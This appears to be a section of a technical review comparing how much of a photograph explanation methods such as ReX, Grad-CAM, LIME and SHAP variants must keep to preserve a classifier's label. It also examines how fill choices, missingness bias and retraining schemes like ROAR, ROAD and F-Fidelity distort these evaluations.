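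The study covered six colour datasets, with a classifier based on ResNet-50 for each, and five explanation methods: plain saliency, input × gradient, KernelSHAP, FastSHAP and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by averaging gradients between the photograph and reference images. Covered pixels took the average colour. The researchers selected either single pixels or superpixels from the SLIC algorithm. In a third version they also standardised each map before choosing the superpixels, by subtracting the map's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. These are the results on Imagenette at 95% confidence, with the kept share first and the preservation rate on 1,001 test images in brackets:

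| Method | Pixels | Superpixels | Superpixels, standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.374 (0.848) | 0.367 (0.960) | 0.337 (0.965) |
| Saliency | 0.674 (0.872) | 0.589 (0.961) | 0.479 (0.946) |
| GradientSHAP | 0.795 (0.902) | 0.641 (0.970) | 0.384 (0.940) |
| Input × gradient | 0.810 (0.904) | 0.561 (0.960) | 0.499 (0.938) |
| KernelSHAP | 0.958 (0.960) | 0.955 (0.957) | 0.950 (0.955) |

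The results, taken at face value, show that an explanation must keep between a third and nearly all of a photograph to preserve 95% of predictions, depending on the method. FastSHAP needs the least and KernelSHAP the most. Both estimate Shapley values, so FastSHAP's advantage must come from how it estimates them or from the second network it uses to handle missing patches.

For FastSHAP, pixels and superpixels seem to do equally well, with kept shares of 0.374 and 0.367. But the pixel version preserved only 84.8% of the labels. Other confidence levels allow a fairer comparison:

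| Confidence level | Pixels: kept share | Pixels: preservation rate | Superpixels: kept share | Superpixels: preservation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.108 | 0.777 | 0.226 | 0.901 |
| 90% | 0.161 | 0.807 | 0.271 | 0.929 |
| 95% | 0.374 | 0.848 | 0.367 | 0.960 |
| 99% | 0.802 | 0.964 | 0.588 | 0.988 |

To preserve about 96% of the labels, FastSHAP needed 80% of the photograph when keeping single pixels, but only 37% when keeping superpixels. Preserving the labels of the last few images also required much more area. Raising the superpixel preservation rate from 0.901 to 0.988 took more than two and a half times as much of the image.

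The kept share also varied widely between datasets. With superpixels at 95% confidence:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | FastSHAP | Saliency | GradientSHAP | Input × gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 10 | 19,895 | 0.244 | 0.687 | 0.675 | 0.659 | 0.945 |
| Dogs and Cats | 2 | 23,500 | 0.361 | 0.502 | 0.490 | 0.461 | 0.955 |
| Imagenette | 10 | 8,522 | 0.367 | 0.589 | 0.641 | 0.561 | 0.955 |
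| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 37 | 3,312 | 0.566 | 0.670 | 0.681 | 0.673 | 0.959 |
| Cards | 53 | 6,099 | 0.658 | 0.932 | 0.935 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| Flowers 102 | 102 | 1,020 | 0.948 | 0.824 | 0.822 | 0.790 | 0.957 |

Datasets with more classes generally required larger regions, as one would expect if the visible part has to rule out more alternatives. The number of training images may matter as well. Flowers 102 has the most classes and by far the fewest training images, and FastSHAP, which has to learn from examples, lost its lead there. The study can't separate the two explanations because it didn't vary them independently. (The paper's comparison of preservation rates contains a copying error for Cards: from FastSHAP onwards, the row repeats FastSHAP's own rates at four confidence levels.)

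### Why KernelSHAP kept almost everything

KernelSHAP's kept share on Imagenette, pixel by pixel, was 0.958 with a standard deviation of 0.202. For a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 and has an average of 0.958, the largest possible standard deviation is

√(0.958 × 0.042) ≈ 0.201

which agrees with the reported figure after rounding. The maximum occurs only if every value is 0 or 1. KernelSHAP must therefore have kept practically the whole photograph in about 96% of cases and practically nothing in the other 4%. The same calculation fits its pixel results on all six datasets.

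We can learn almost nothing about KernelSHAP's maps from its preservation rate of 0.960, because any method can preserve a label by keeping the whole photograph. On Dogs and Cats, its pixel version reached 1.000 even though it kept nothing of about 4% of the images, so the classifier must have given those blank images the same labels as the originals.

Tied scores are a likely cause of the pattern. If most pixels in a map have the same score, a threshold just below that score keeps nearly all of them and one just above it keeps nearly none. Standardising a map doesn't break ties, which would explain why it made so little difference to KernelSHAP. Another rule tested in the paper adds pixels in order until their scores reach a fixed total, so it can stop partway through a tie. KernelSHAP's standard deviation on Imagenette fell to 0.043 under this rule, but its average kept share was still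 0.975, so the order of its pixels was of little use either.

### Why a common threshold favours some maps

A common threshold also penalises maps whose scale varies between photographs. Suppose one map's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 1, and each photograph needs its top 10% of pixels to keep its label. The right thresholds are 9 and 0.9. A common threshold must be 0.9 or lower to preserve both labels, and at 0.9 it keeps 91% of the first photograph and 10% of the second. The average kept share is about 50%, although both maps rank the pixels well enough for 10% to suffice.

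Standardising the scores removes this difference. It reduced GradientSHAP's kept share on Imagenette from 0.641 to 0.384, and saliency's on Dogs and Cats from 0.502 to 0.305, close to FastSHAP's 0.283. A good deal of FastSHAP's advantage on these datasets therefore came from the consistent scale of its scores.

The improvement is a little smaller than it looks, because standardising also made some regions lose the predicted label. Saliency's preservation rate on Dogs and Cats dropped from 0.963 to 0.913, and regions can be smaller when fewer of them preserve the label. Standardising also didn't help on Flowers 102, where the regions of all three gradient-based methods grew slightly.

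Even with identical scales, a common rule has to keep enough to preserve the labels of difficult photographs. Suppose nine out of ten photographs need their top 3% to preserve the label and the tenth needs its top 40%. If each has its own cut-off, the average kept share is 6.7%. A rule that keeps the same share of every photograph has to keep 40% to preserve all ten labels. The figures from the conformal study therefore show how much to keep in the more demanding case where nobody checks each photograph.

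### Why the preservation rate can miss its target

On Imagenette, the pixel versions of four methods preserved between 84.8% and 90.4% of labels, well short of 95%. Chance can't explain the gap, because with 1,001 test images, random variation around 95% would typically be less than one percentage point. On Dogs and Cats, with 9,312 test images, GradientSHAP preserved only 78.7%.

The procedure comes with a proof that, if the calibration and test images come from the same source, a new image's own threshold σ is below the common threshold at most 5% of the time. Otherwise, the kept region contains the smallest region that preserved the label. This is slightly different from preserving the label, but the proof treats it as enough, which it would be if adding pixels to that smallest region could never change the label.

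Real classifiers can change their prediction when more of the image is shown. In Kelly and Chockler's ladybug example, adding a few pixels from the same photograph changed the label from ladybug to newt. Suppose an image keeps its label with the top 1% of pixels visible, loses it between 2% and 30%, and regains it above that. Calibration records the threshold for 1%. If the common threshold later keeps 20% of a similar image, the label changes, even though the region contains everything that calibration required.

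When only 1% of the image is kept, matches may often be accidental, because the classifier gives even an almost blank image some label. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, up to a tenth of the images could match by accident.

A stricter calibration would record the point from which every larger region also keeps the label. The proof would then cover preservation itself, at least for the thresholds the researchers try. The regions would probably be larger, so the kept shares in the study are likely too small for a true 95% guarantee with single pixels. Superpixels came much closer to the target on Imagenette, but on Oxford-IIIT Pet and Flowers 102 most of their rates were also between 0.90 and 0.94.

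### Searching for a small region directly

Saliency, LIME and the SHAP methods score pixels or superpixels without aiming for a small region that preserves the label. Other methods look for such a region directly. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the original label when a fixed value replaces all the others. They derive the definition from actual causality, a formal theory of what it means for one event to have caused another. Checking whether a set of pixels is exactly minimal is intractable, so their tool, ReX, approximates it:

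1. Divide the photograph at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier with each combination of rectangles visible. There are 15 combinations, including the whole photograph.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility of 1 divided by the size of the smallest combination that contains it and preserves the label. If one rectangle is enough on its own, it gets 1. If two are needed together, each gets 1/2.
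4. Divide the responsible rectangles again in the same way, and continue until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels.
5. Repeat the process from 20 random starting divisions and average the results, which gives every pixel a rank.
6. Start from a fully covered image and uncover pixels in order of rank until the classifier returns the original label.

The resulting region always preserves the label, because ReX checks it with the classifier, but it may contain unnecessary pixels. For example, the toy classifier needs both ears to recognise a dog. If the ranking is ear, collar, ear, the last step keeps all three, although the two ears would have been enough.

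When a region covering 3% of a photograph is enough for the classifier's prediction, other regions may be enough too. For a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, ReX found that the rear tyre was enough for "bus". It also found a second region made up of two separate pieces, the front tyre and a small part of the rear one. A photograph of a starfish had four separate regions that were each enough.

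Kelly and Chockler used the ReX ranking on three networks and three datasets, and needed an average of 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the photograph, to preserve the label. When they used LIME's ranking instead and left the rest of the procedure unchanged, they needed about 14%. Grad-CAM's ranking required 5% on a ResNet-50 but 61% on Swin-T, a type of vision transformer.

The rankings differed much less when the region also had to be necessary and reproduce the original confidence exactly. ReX then needed about 53% of the photograph, LIME 54% and Grad-CAM 59%, much more than the label alone requires. Some of this area consists of unimportant pixels, which the algorithm adds to lower the confidence when a smaller region scores higher than the full photograph.

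### The same cut-off for every ranking

Chockler and colleagues made the most useful comparison for separating the quality of a ranking from the choice of cut-off. They took the maps from eight other methods and applied the last step of ReX to each one: uncover pixels in order until the original label returns. Every photograph gets its own cut-off, and every label survives in the end, because the last possible step shows the whole photograph. Only the ranking differs. These are the average kept shares on ImageNet photographs for seven of the methods and ReX:

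| Ranking | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 18.5% | 39.0% | 11.2% |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 38.7% | 13.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

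ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design features from vision transformers. ReX gave the smallest regions on all three networks, but it builds its ranking from the same kind of test, so the results for the other methods are more informative. On ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, the Grad-CAM and LIME rankings gave regions of 3% to 7% of the image, not much larger than those from ReX. Both methods can therefore identify a small region that preserves the label, if someone finds the right cut-off for each photograph.

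KernelSHAP's ranking was almost useless. Its insertion and deletion scores show most clearly that the ranking was hardly distinguishable from a random order. If pixels are ordered at random, uncovering half of them produces the same kind of image as covering half, so the two scores should be equal on average if both use the same fill. KernelSHAP's insertion and deletion scores were 0.25 and 0.26 on ResNet-50, 0.354 and 0.352 on the vision transformer, and 0.404 and 0.406 on ConvNeXt.

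Chockler and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP may not suit images, but their results don't establish this. They ran every tool with its default settings, and KernelSHAP needs more altered copies of an image as the number of features grows. It might do much better with larger regions and more copies. The study doesn't include a random ranking, so KernelSHAP's figures are the closest thing to a baseline. They suggest that roughly half to two thirds of a photograph's pixels must be uncovered in random order before the label returns.

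Against this baseline, integrated gradients did only moderately well, and Grad-CAM on the vision transformer did worse than KernelSHAP. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a convolutional layer, which an ordinary vision transformer doesn't produce in the same form, so the result may depend heavily on which internal layer the software used instead. ReX found regions of 17% for the transformer, so Grad-CAM's 63% doesn't show that the model needs that much of the photograph.

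A poor result on this test doesn't always mean that a ranking is wrong. GradientSHAP needed 28.6% of the photograph on ResNet-50, but it had the lowest deletion score of all the methods (0.098, compared with 0.407 for Grad-CAM and 0.340 for ReX), meaning that covering its top pixels destroyed the prediction fastest. Those pixels therefore matter to the classifier, although it can't recognise the image from them alone. The low score may also come partly from the harsh texture that covering scattered pixels adds to the image. Chockler and colleagues object to deletion scores because, if a photograph has several sufficient regions, a map that ranks all of them highly takes longer to destroy the prediction than one that finds a single region.

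### The same search on fifteen networks

How much of the image must stay visible also depends on the classifier. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 15 networks from five families, setting masked pixels to zero after normalisation. EVA is a family of vision transformers whose largest model in the study has about a billion parameters, and Inception is an older convolutional family.

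| Family, three networks each | Average kept share | Accuracy on 500 labelled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| Vision transformer | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

The average region varied by a factor of five between networks, even though the explanation method, the fill and the photographs were the same. Networks with similar names can also differ widely. ReX needed 3.3% of the image with Chockler and colleagues' ResNet-50, but about 14% with these ResNet-152 networks. Differences in photographs, training and input size may all contribute to the gap, so a kept share for "a ResNet" is hard to interpret without knowing the exact model.

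The regions were often in different places, too. The researchers measured overlap with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in region A + pixels in region B)

The Dice coefficient is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions with nothing in common. Between the best networks of each family, it averaged from 0.14 to 0.30. These values are low partly because the regions differ in size. The largest EVA model's regions cover 5.4% of a photograph and Inception V4's cover 23%. For regions of these sizes, the coefficient can't exceed about 0.38, even if the smaller lies entirely inside the larger, and two random regions would score about 0.09. The average for this pair was 0.14, which is closer to chance than to the maximum. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) also finds that different architectures often rely on different sufficient regions while preserving the output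 about equally well.

Wrong predictions needed slightly larger regions than correct ones, by 2.6 percentage points after Kelly and colleagues adjusted for differences between the networks. They suggest treating an unusually large region as a warning that the prediction may be wrong. But the difference is small compared with the variation between networks, so this check would need to be calibrated separately for each network.

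They also suspect that very small regions are a sign of overfitting. Small regions could also mean that some networks handle covered pixels better. Every image in the search is mostly fill, and a network whose prediction is easily disrupted by the fill will need more of the photograph to recover its label. Inception's kept share of 25% can therefore reflect sensitivity to the fill as much as a need for more evidence.

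### Learned masks and other units

Instead of ranking pixels, some researchers train a network to draw the kept region. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, train a small autoencoder to produce a mask m that is close to 0 or 1 at every pixel, while the classifier, a ResNet-18, stays fixed. The masked photograph is e = m ⊙ x. Training minimises a weighted sum of several terms:

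- the distance between the classifier's internal activations for x and for e, at five layers;
- the difference between the class probabilities for x and for e, plus a penalty for losing the original label;
- the area of the mask, ‖m‖₁;
- ‖m − m²‖₁, which is zero only if every value in the mask is 0 or 1;
- the differences between neighbouring mask values, which discourages scattered dots;
- a penalty for losing the label when random values replace the covered pixels.

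The last term matters because a region that preserves the prediction with only one fill may depend on that fill. The activation term is stricter than the keep-only test because the masked photograph must produce similar internal values as well as the same label.

In one example, a mask that kept about 5% of the pixels preserved the label for a photograph of an Entlebucher, a Swiss mountain dog, and increased the classifier's confidence. For an otter, about 2% was enough. In a photograph of a wooden toilet seat that the classifier had labelled "paintbrush", the mask selected the decorative print on the seat, which suggests a cause for the mistake.

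These are individual examples, and the paper gives no preservation rate over a dataset. The mask sizes also depend on the weights of the terms. When Suhail and colleagues reduced the weight of the area term, the mask grew from a small patch to the whole dog. A figure of 2% or 5% therefore shows that a small region can be enough to preserve the prediction, but it doesn't measure how much of the image the classifier normally uses.

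Other direct searches use units that are larger or more abstract than pixels. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) looks for minimal sets of superpixels that retain at least 90% of the original class score when the rest of the photograph is blurred, and often finds several sets for one image. *DD-CAM* (2026) selects a network's internal feature maps or patch tokens. It guarantees that no single remaining unit is redundant, but a small number of feature maps can correspond to a large area of the photograph. Neither kind of minimal set can be compared directly with ReX's 3% to 4% of pixels.

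### A problem of ranking or of cut-off

The results for GradientSHAP show how much the cut-off can matter. With single pixels and one threshold for all of Imagenette, it kept 79.5% of each photograph on average. With superpixels and standardised scores, it kept 38.4%, although GradientSHAP computed its scores in the same way. This comparison is controlled except for a small rise in the preservation rate, from 0.902 to 0.940. With a separate cut-off for each photograph, Chockler and colleagues needed 28.6% on the full ImageNet, whose thousand classes should make the task harder. That result isn't a controlled comparison with the other two, because the networks and photographs differ between the studies.

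The way a method ranks pixels still accounts for large differences. On the same ResNet-50 and with the same cutting rule, Grad-CAM needed 4.9% of the photograph, integrated gradients 40.6% and KernelSHAP 66.9%. If the ranking is nearly random, no cut-off will give a small region that preserves the prediction. Some of the gap between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, however, arises because Grad-CAM's top pixels are adjacent while those of integrated gradients are scattered. Grouping the scores into superpixels before ranking them might narrow this gap, as it did in the conformal study.

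The main difficulty for LIME, and for Grad-CAM on a convolutional network, is thus deciding how much of the map to keep. Their maps usually contain a small region that preserves the label, but showing the top five superpixels, or everything above a fixed colour, may keep too little of the image or more than is needed. Finding the right cut-off requires extra runs of the classifier. In Chockler and colleagues' tests, these runs increased Grad-CAM's time per photograph from almost nothing to about four seconds.

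Stopping as soon as the label returns also has a weakness, because it accepts accidental matches. The next few pixels might change the label again, as they did for the ladybug, and the classifier may have very little confidence in the region. The small averages for ReX, Grad-CAM and LIME therefore understate how much of the image must be kept. A more cautious rule would keep adding pixels until the label had stayed the same through several additions, or until the confidence reached a chosen share of its value on the full image.

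## What replaces the removed pixels

If an explanation keeps 5% of a photograph, the other 95% of the classifier's input is fill. The predicted label can change because the explanation left out evidence or because the fill introduced something new. The likelihood of the second cause depends on the network and the fill.

### Why a convolutional network cannot skip a pixel

A convolutional network computes each value in its first layer from a small square of pixels, multiplying every number in the square by a weight and adding up the results. In a ResNet-50, the square is 7 × 7 pixels with three colour channels, so each sum has 147 terms. Every term needs a number, so a pixel cannot be left out.

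Replacing pixels with zero can change a filter's output, even though zero times any weight is zero, because the missing term may have balanced the others. For example, a filter that subtracts the left pixel from the right one returns 0 on an even lawn where every normalised value is 0.5. If zeros cover the right half of the lawn, the filter returns 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 along the border, as it would for a real edge. Covering that half with black, which is about −2 after normalisation, gives about −2.5.

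The amount of false edge depends on the shape of the covered area. A photograph cut into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 364 sides shared by neighbouring patches. Blacking out half of the patches at random leaves about 183 of those sides between a black patch and a visible one, which creates some 2,900 pixels of straight edge. Blacking out the top half of the picture creates 224 pixels. Two maps that keep the same area can therefore give the network very different amounts of false evidence.

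### Crossword puzzles and mazes

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded how a ResNet-50's predictions changed. They removed the patches either in random order, from most to least salient, or from least to most salient, using the ResNet-50's own gradient map to measure salience.

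The ResNet-50 mislabelled a photograph of a flatworm in all three orders, as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". Across the dataset, with half of each image black, predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

Labels also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first. This alone is not conclusive, because a gradient map can rank useful pixels low. The wrong labels are better evidence, because losing part of a spaniel might change the label to another breed but shouldn't change it to "crossword puzzle". Jain and colleagues measured how closely the old and new labels were related in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. With a quarter of the image black, the ResNet-50's new labels were already largely unrelated to the original ones.

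The effect also appeared when the replacement was the average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel. It appeared in other convolutional networks too, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Very large patches reduced it, as expected if the edges between patches cause part of the problem.

LIME fits its surrogate to such images, so the bias can enter the map before anyone tests it. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps of the same photographs with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to zero or to full strength. They compared the top patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet-50, the maps agreed little more than random ones. Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise, since each map used 1,000 altered copies to score about 200 patches. Two runs with the same colour would also have differed somewhat.

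The researchers also covered the patches ranked highest by four sources: the ResNet-50's own LIME map, the map of an identical network trained from a different random start, a vision transformer's map and a random ranking. All four changed the ResNet-50's predictions at roughly the same rate. A network's own map should do better than a random one, so either LIME had failed or the test couldn't detect that it had worked. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 trained on partly blackened images, its own LIME map did best. This suggests that the black patches had made both the maps and the test unreliable.

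### What each fill leaves and adds

Every fill leaves some of the old information in place or adds something new, and most do both:

| Fill | What can remain of the covered area | What the fill can add |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Areas that were already black | Dark shapes with hard edges |
| Average colour | Areas close to the average | Flat patches, usually with weaker edges |
| Noise | Very little | Fine texture that photographs rarely contain |
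| Blur | Colours and the broad layout | An out-of-focus look |
| Generated content | Whatever the generator can infer from the visible part | Plausible objects that were not in the photograph |

With any fill, the outline of the covered area can also carry information. A bird-shaped black hole still has the shape of a bird.

Jain and colleagues found less missingness bias when the removed pixels were blurred than when they were filled with a flat colour, though the ResNets still had some. But blur removes less information, and they noticed that a person could often roughly tell the class of a completely blurred photograph. If a classifier predicts the same label after the background is blurred, the background may still have contributed to that prediction.

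Picard and colleagues measured this trade-off. They used the drop in class scores to measure how much information a fill removes, and the distance to the nearest ordinary image in the network's internal features to measure how unnatural the result is. Fills that removed more information also produced less natural images. They then generated a fill for each network by searching for an image that brings the activations in its second-to-last layer to zero. This improved the trade-off, but because each network needs its own fill, different networks no longer receive the same test images.

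The fill can also determine which explanation performs best. In a linear model, where the score is the sum of each input x_i times its weight w_i, setting input i to zero changes the score by w_i x_i, which is exactly what input × gradient measures. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by w_i / 2 on average, whatever the original value. For an input of 5 with weight 1 and an input of 1 with weight 3, the changes are 5 and 3 with zeros but average 0.5 and 1.5 with noise, so the order of the two inputs reverses.

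Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet-50 and found that the methods' ranking by deletion score depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels. The ranking by insertion score was more stable, but 80% of that score came from images very unlike ordinary photographs. Keep-only images with a small visible region fall in that part of the insertion curve. Stable results there may partly reflect that some maps are better at bringing the network back to familiar input.

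### Colour as evidence

A fill always has a colour, and that colour may be evidence for a class. Covering the red part of a stop sign with red keeps most of the colour evidence, while covering it with blue removes the red and adds evidence for another kind of sign.

MC-RISE, the colour-wise version of RISE by Hatakeyama and colleagues, makes use of this:

1. Divide the image into a coarse grid and decide at random, with a probability of one half, whether to cover each cell.
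2. Give every covered cell one of five colours at random: red, green, blue, white or black.
3. Enlarge the mask with smooth transitions, shift it slightly and run the classifier.
4. Repeat this 8,000 times.
5. For each pixel and colour, compare the class probability when that colour covers the pixel with the probability when the pixel is visible.

For pixel λ and colour k, the score is

S(λ, k) = E[ P | colour k covers λ ] − E[ P | λ is visible ]

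where P is the probability of the class and E is the average over the random masks. For example, suppose the average probability of "stop sign" is 0.60 when a pixel on the rim is visible, 0.58 when red covers it and 0.30 when blue does. The scores are −0.02 for red and −0.30 for blue, so the network depends on the pixel's redness and hardly notices a red fill. If all five colours gave about −0.30, the texture or shape would matter more than the colour. A positive score means that the class would become more probable if the pixel had the fill's colour.

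On a blue traffic sign with a white arrow, covering the area near the arrow lowered the probability whatever the fill colour, which suggests that the arrow's shape matters. Covering the area near the rim with green or blue raised the probability. A keep-only test that covers this area with blue would therefore be easier to pass than one that covers it with black.

MC-RISE can't completely separate colour from texture, because a flat colour also removes the texture. The average for each colour is noisier than the average for the visible pixel, because at any one position each colour appears in about 800 of the 8,000 masks, while the pixel is visible in 4,000. MC-RISE still gives a practical reason to repeat the keep-only test with several colours, especially for signs, flowers and other classes that differ mainly in colour.

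### Retraining on masked images

One way to stop masks from confusing a network is to train it on masked images. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2018 under the name remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the dataset.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels with a fixed value.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered images.
4. Measure how much less accurate it is than the original.

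The new network is trained on images that contain the fill, so covered pixels no longer differ from its training data. A larger loss of accuracy counts in favour of the map.

But the new network isn't the one the maps explain. In the max version of the toy dog classifier, where either ear is enough, a correct map marks both ears. If ROAR covers the ears throughout the training set, the new network may learn to recognise dogs by their collars and stay accurate. The map would then get a poor score even though it describes the original classifier correctly. ROAR also needs new training runs for every explanation method.

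The mask can also reveal the label, which *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls class information leakage. If a map outlines every bird precisely, the new network can learn that a bird-shaped hole means "bird", and the map again scores poorly because it is accurate.

Jain and colleagues avoided this leak by blacking out a random half of the patches during training, so the choice of patches was unrelated to the class. Their retrained ResNet-50 kept its predictions with many more patches missing. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors and produced a different network from the original, so the method doesn't help explain an existing classifier. Someone choosing a classifier for a new project could train it this way from the start and then explain that same network.

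### Filling from the neighbours

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* proposes ROAD (remove and debias) to counter the leak. ROAD sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Because many neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the covered area by its smoothness.

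Interpolating the removed pixels from the visible ones hides the mask much better than a fixed colour does, but it can restore what the test was supposed to remove. If 10% of the pixels are visible and evenly scattered, almost every missing pixel has a visible one nearby, and interpolation gives a rough copy of the whole photograph. If the visible 10% form one block, interpolation can only spread the colours at the block's border over the rest of the image.

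*What Pixels Are Enough?* shows how large this effect is. On 100 ImageNet photographs, it kept 10% of the pixels, filled in the rest with ROAD and recorded the average probability of the original class:

| Kept pixels (10%) | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by SEAMS, the paper's own method | 58.8% | 67.7% |
| Random, scattered | 51.6% | 43.9% |
| Chosen by integrated gradients | 28.3% | 47.1% |
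| One box in the centre | 13.5% | 17.4% |

On the transformer, random pixels did far better than those chosen by integrated gradients. They can't contain better evidence in any useful sense, since the choice didn't depend on the network. Black or grey fill puts scattered pixels at a disadvantage because it creates many edges, while ROAD gives them an advantage. Both fills therefore bias comparisons between a grainy gradient map and a compact Grad-CAM region.

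*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that simple smoothing of the maps, without reference to the network, improved their ROAD scores in most comparisons. Smoothing can't add information about the network, so at least some of the improvement must come from the shape of the mask. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that the interpolation works only for images.

### Fine-tuning with random masks

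*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes an existing network on images with random parts missing. It uses this one network to compare all the explanation methods, so no method needs its own training run. Because the missing parts are random, their shapes can't reveal the class.

During evaluation, F-Fidelity never removes a larger share of the image than it did during fine-tuning. It randomly samples either the pixels that the map ranks high or those it ranks low, and removes only the sampled pixels.

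To test the measure, the researchers began with reasonable maps and added increasing amounts of random noise, so the correct ranking was known. When a test covers the top pixels, noisier maps should cause a smaller loss of accuracy. The correlation between noise and loss should therefore be −1. These are the results for a ResNet:

| Images and starting map | Ordinary covering | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
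|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad (squared) | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad (squared) | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |

Both datasets contain small colour photographs. On CIFAR-100, ordinary covering and ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps almost exactly backwards, so the noisiest maps scored best.

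When the test kept the top pixels instead, every measure ranked the maps correctly, with a correlation of 1.00. False edges could explain the results of both tests. Noise breaks a compact Grad-CAM region into scattered pixels, and covering or keeping only scattered pixels damages the image more than doing the same with a compact region. This extra damage makes the noisy map look better when its top pixels are covered and worse when only those pixels are kept. The keep-only test may therefore have ranked the maps correctly partly because of damage from false edges.

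F-Fidelity also can't directly replace the keep-only test, because it limits how much of each image can be removed. If fine-tuning covered at most 10% of each image, the evaluation can cover at most 10% too. It can show that covering a small sample of the low-ranked pixels has little effect, but not that the top 10% would be enough on their own. The fine-tuned network is closer to the original than one trained from scratch, but it is still a different network.

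### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

A vision transformer can process an image with patches removed and nothing put in their place. It turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. The software can therefore remove a patch by deleting its token. If 20 of 196 patches remain, the later layers process only those 20 tokens.

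Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer avoided most of the missingness bias when patches were dropped rather than filled in. Its predictions stayed spread over many classes, and when a label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. The flatworm, for example, either kept its label or became something like "sea slug". Removing the top patches in the transformer's own LIME map changed its predictions fastest, followed by those in the map of the same type of network from another random start. Removing patches according to the ResNet's map or a random ranking had little effect. The transformer's LIME maps also agreed perfectly across fill colours, but this is because no fill was used, so it isn't evidence that the maps are correct.

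Part of the benefit comes from the transformer itself. It was much less biased than the ResNet even when the researchers blacked out patches, though dropping them worked better. Retraining the transformer with half of the patches missing hardly changed its behaviour, which suggests it could already handle gaps of that size. A keep-only image with 5% of its patches is a harder case.

The method doesn't work on ordinary convolutional networks, and it can only remove whole patches. When Jain and colleagues removed superpixels from the transformer's input, they had to drop every patch that a superpixel touched, which removed more of the image than intended. Low missingness bias also doesn't guarantee small explanations. In Chockler and colleagues' search, which filled in the removed pixels for every network, the vision transformer needed a much larger region than the ResNet-50.

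### Correcting the output or generating the missing part

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the image and the network as they are and correct the class scores. One of their examples is a network that finds a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" once black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible. Their method, MCal, replaces the list of class scores z with

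R(z) = Wz + b

and chooses the numbers in W and b so that masked images get the labels of the corresponding full images as often as possible. A separate correction for each share of covered pixels works better than a single one. It needs only the network's outputs, so it also suits a classifier behind an online service.

The correction needs 12 numbers for three classes but 1,001,000 for the thousand classes of ImageNet, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that so many can overfit. It can make "crossword puzzle" less likely across all masked photographs, but it can't recover a detail that the class scores no longer reflect. It is also trained to return the full image's label whether or not the evidence is still visible, so it could hide some real losses. Their image tests used medical images, and the results may differ for photographs with many classes.

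Unlike blur or interpolation, generative filling paints new content that fits the visible part of the image. This avoids flat patches and hard edges, but the generator may restore the evidence that was removed. If the kept region is a springer spaniel's body, the generator will probably add a springer's head, and the classifier may then recognise the head. The result would be wrongly attributed to the body. If only an ear is visible, the generator may paint a cocker spaniel instead, and the label would change although the classifier might have recognised the springer from its ear.

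Averaging over many generated pictures reduces the influence of any one of them. The average estimates how probable the label is given the visible part, under the distribution of photographs the generator has learned. This estimate can be useful, but it reflects the generator as well as the classifier. Picard and colleagues also found that generative filling still involves a trade-off between removing information and keeping the image natural.

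### What the 2026 comparisons add

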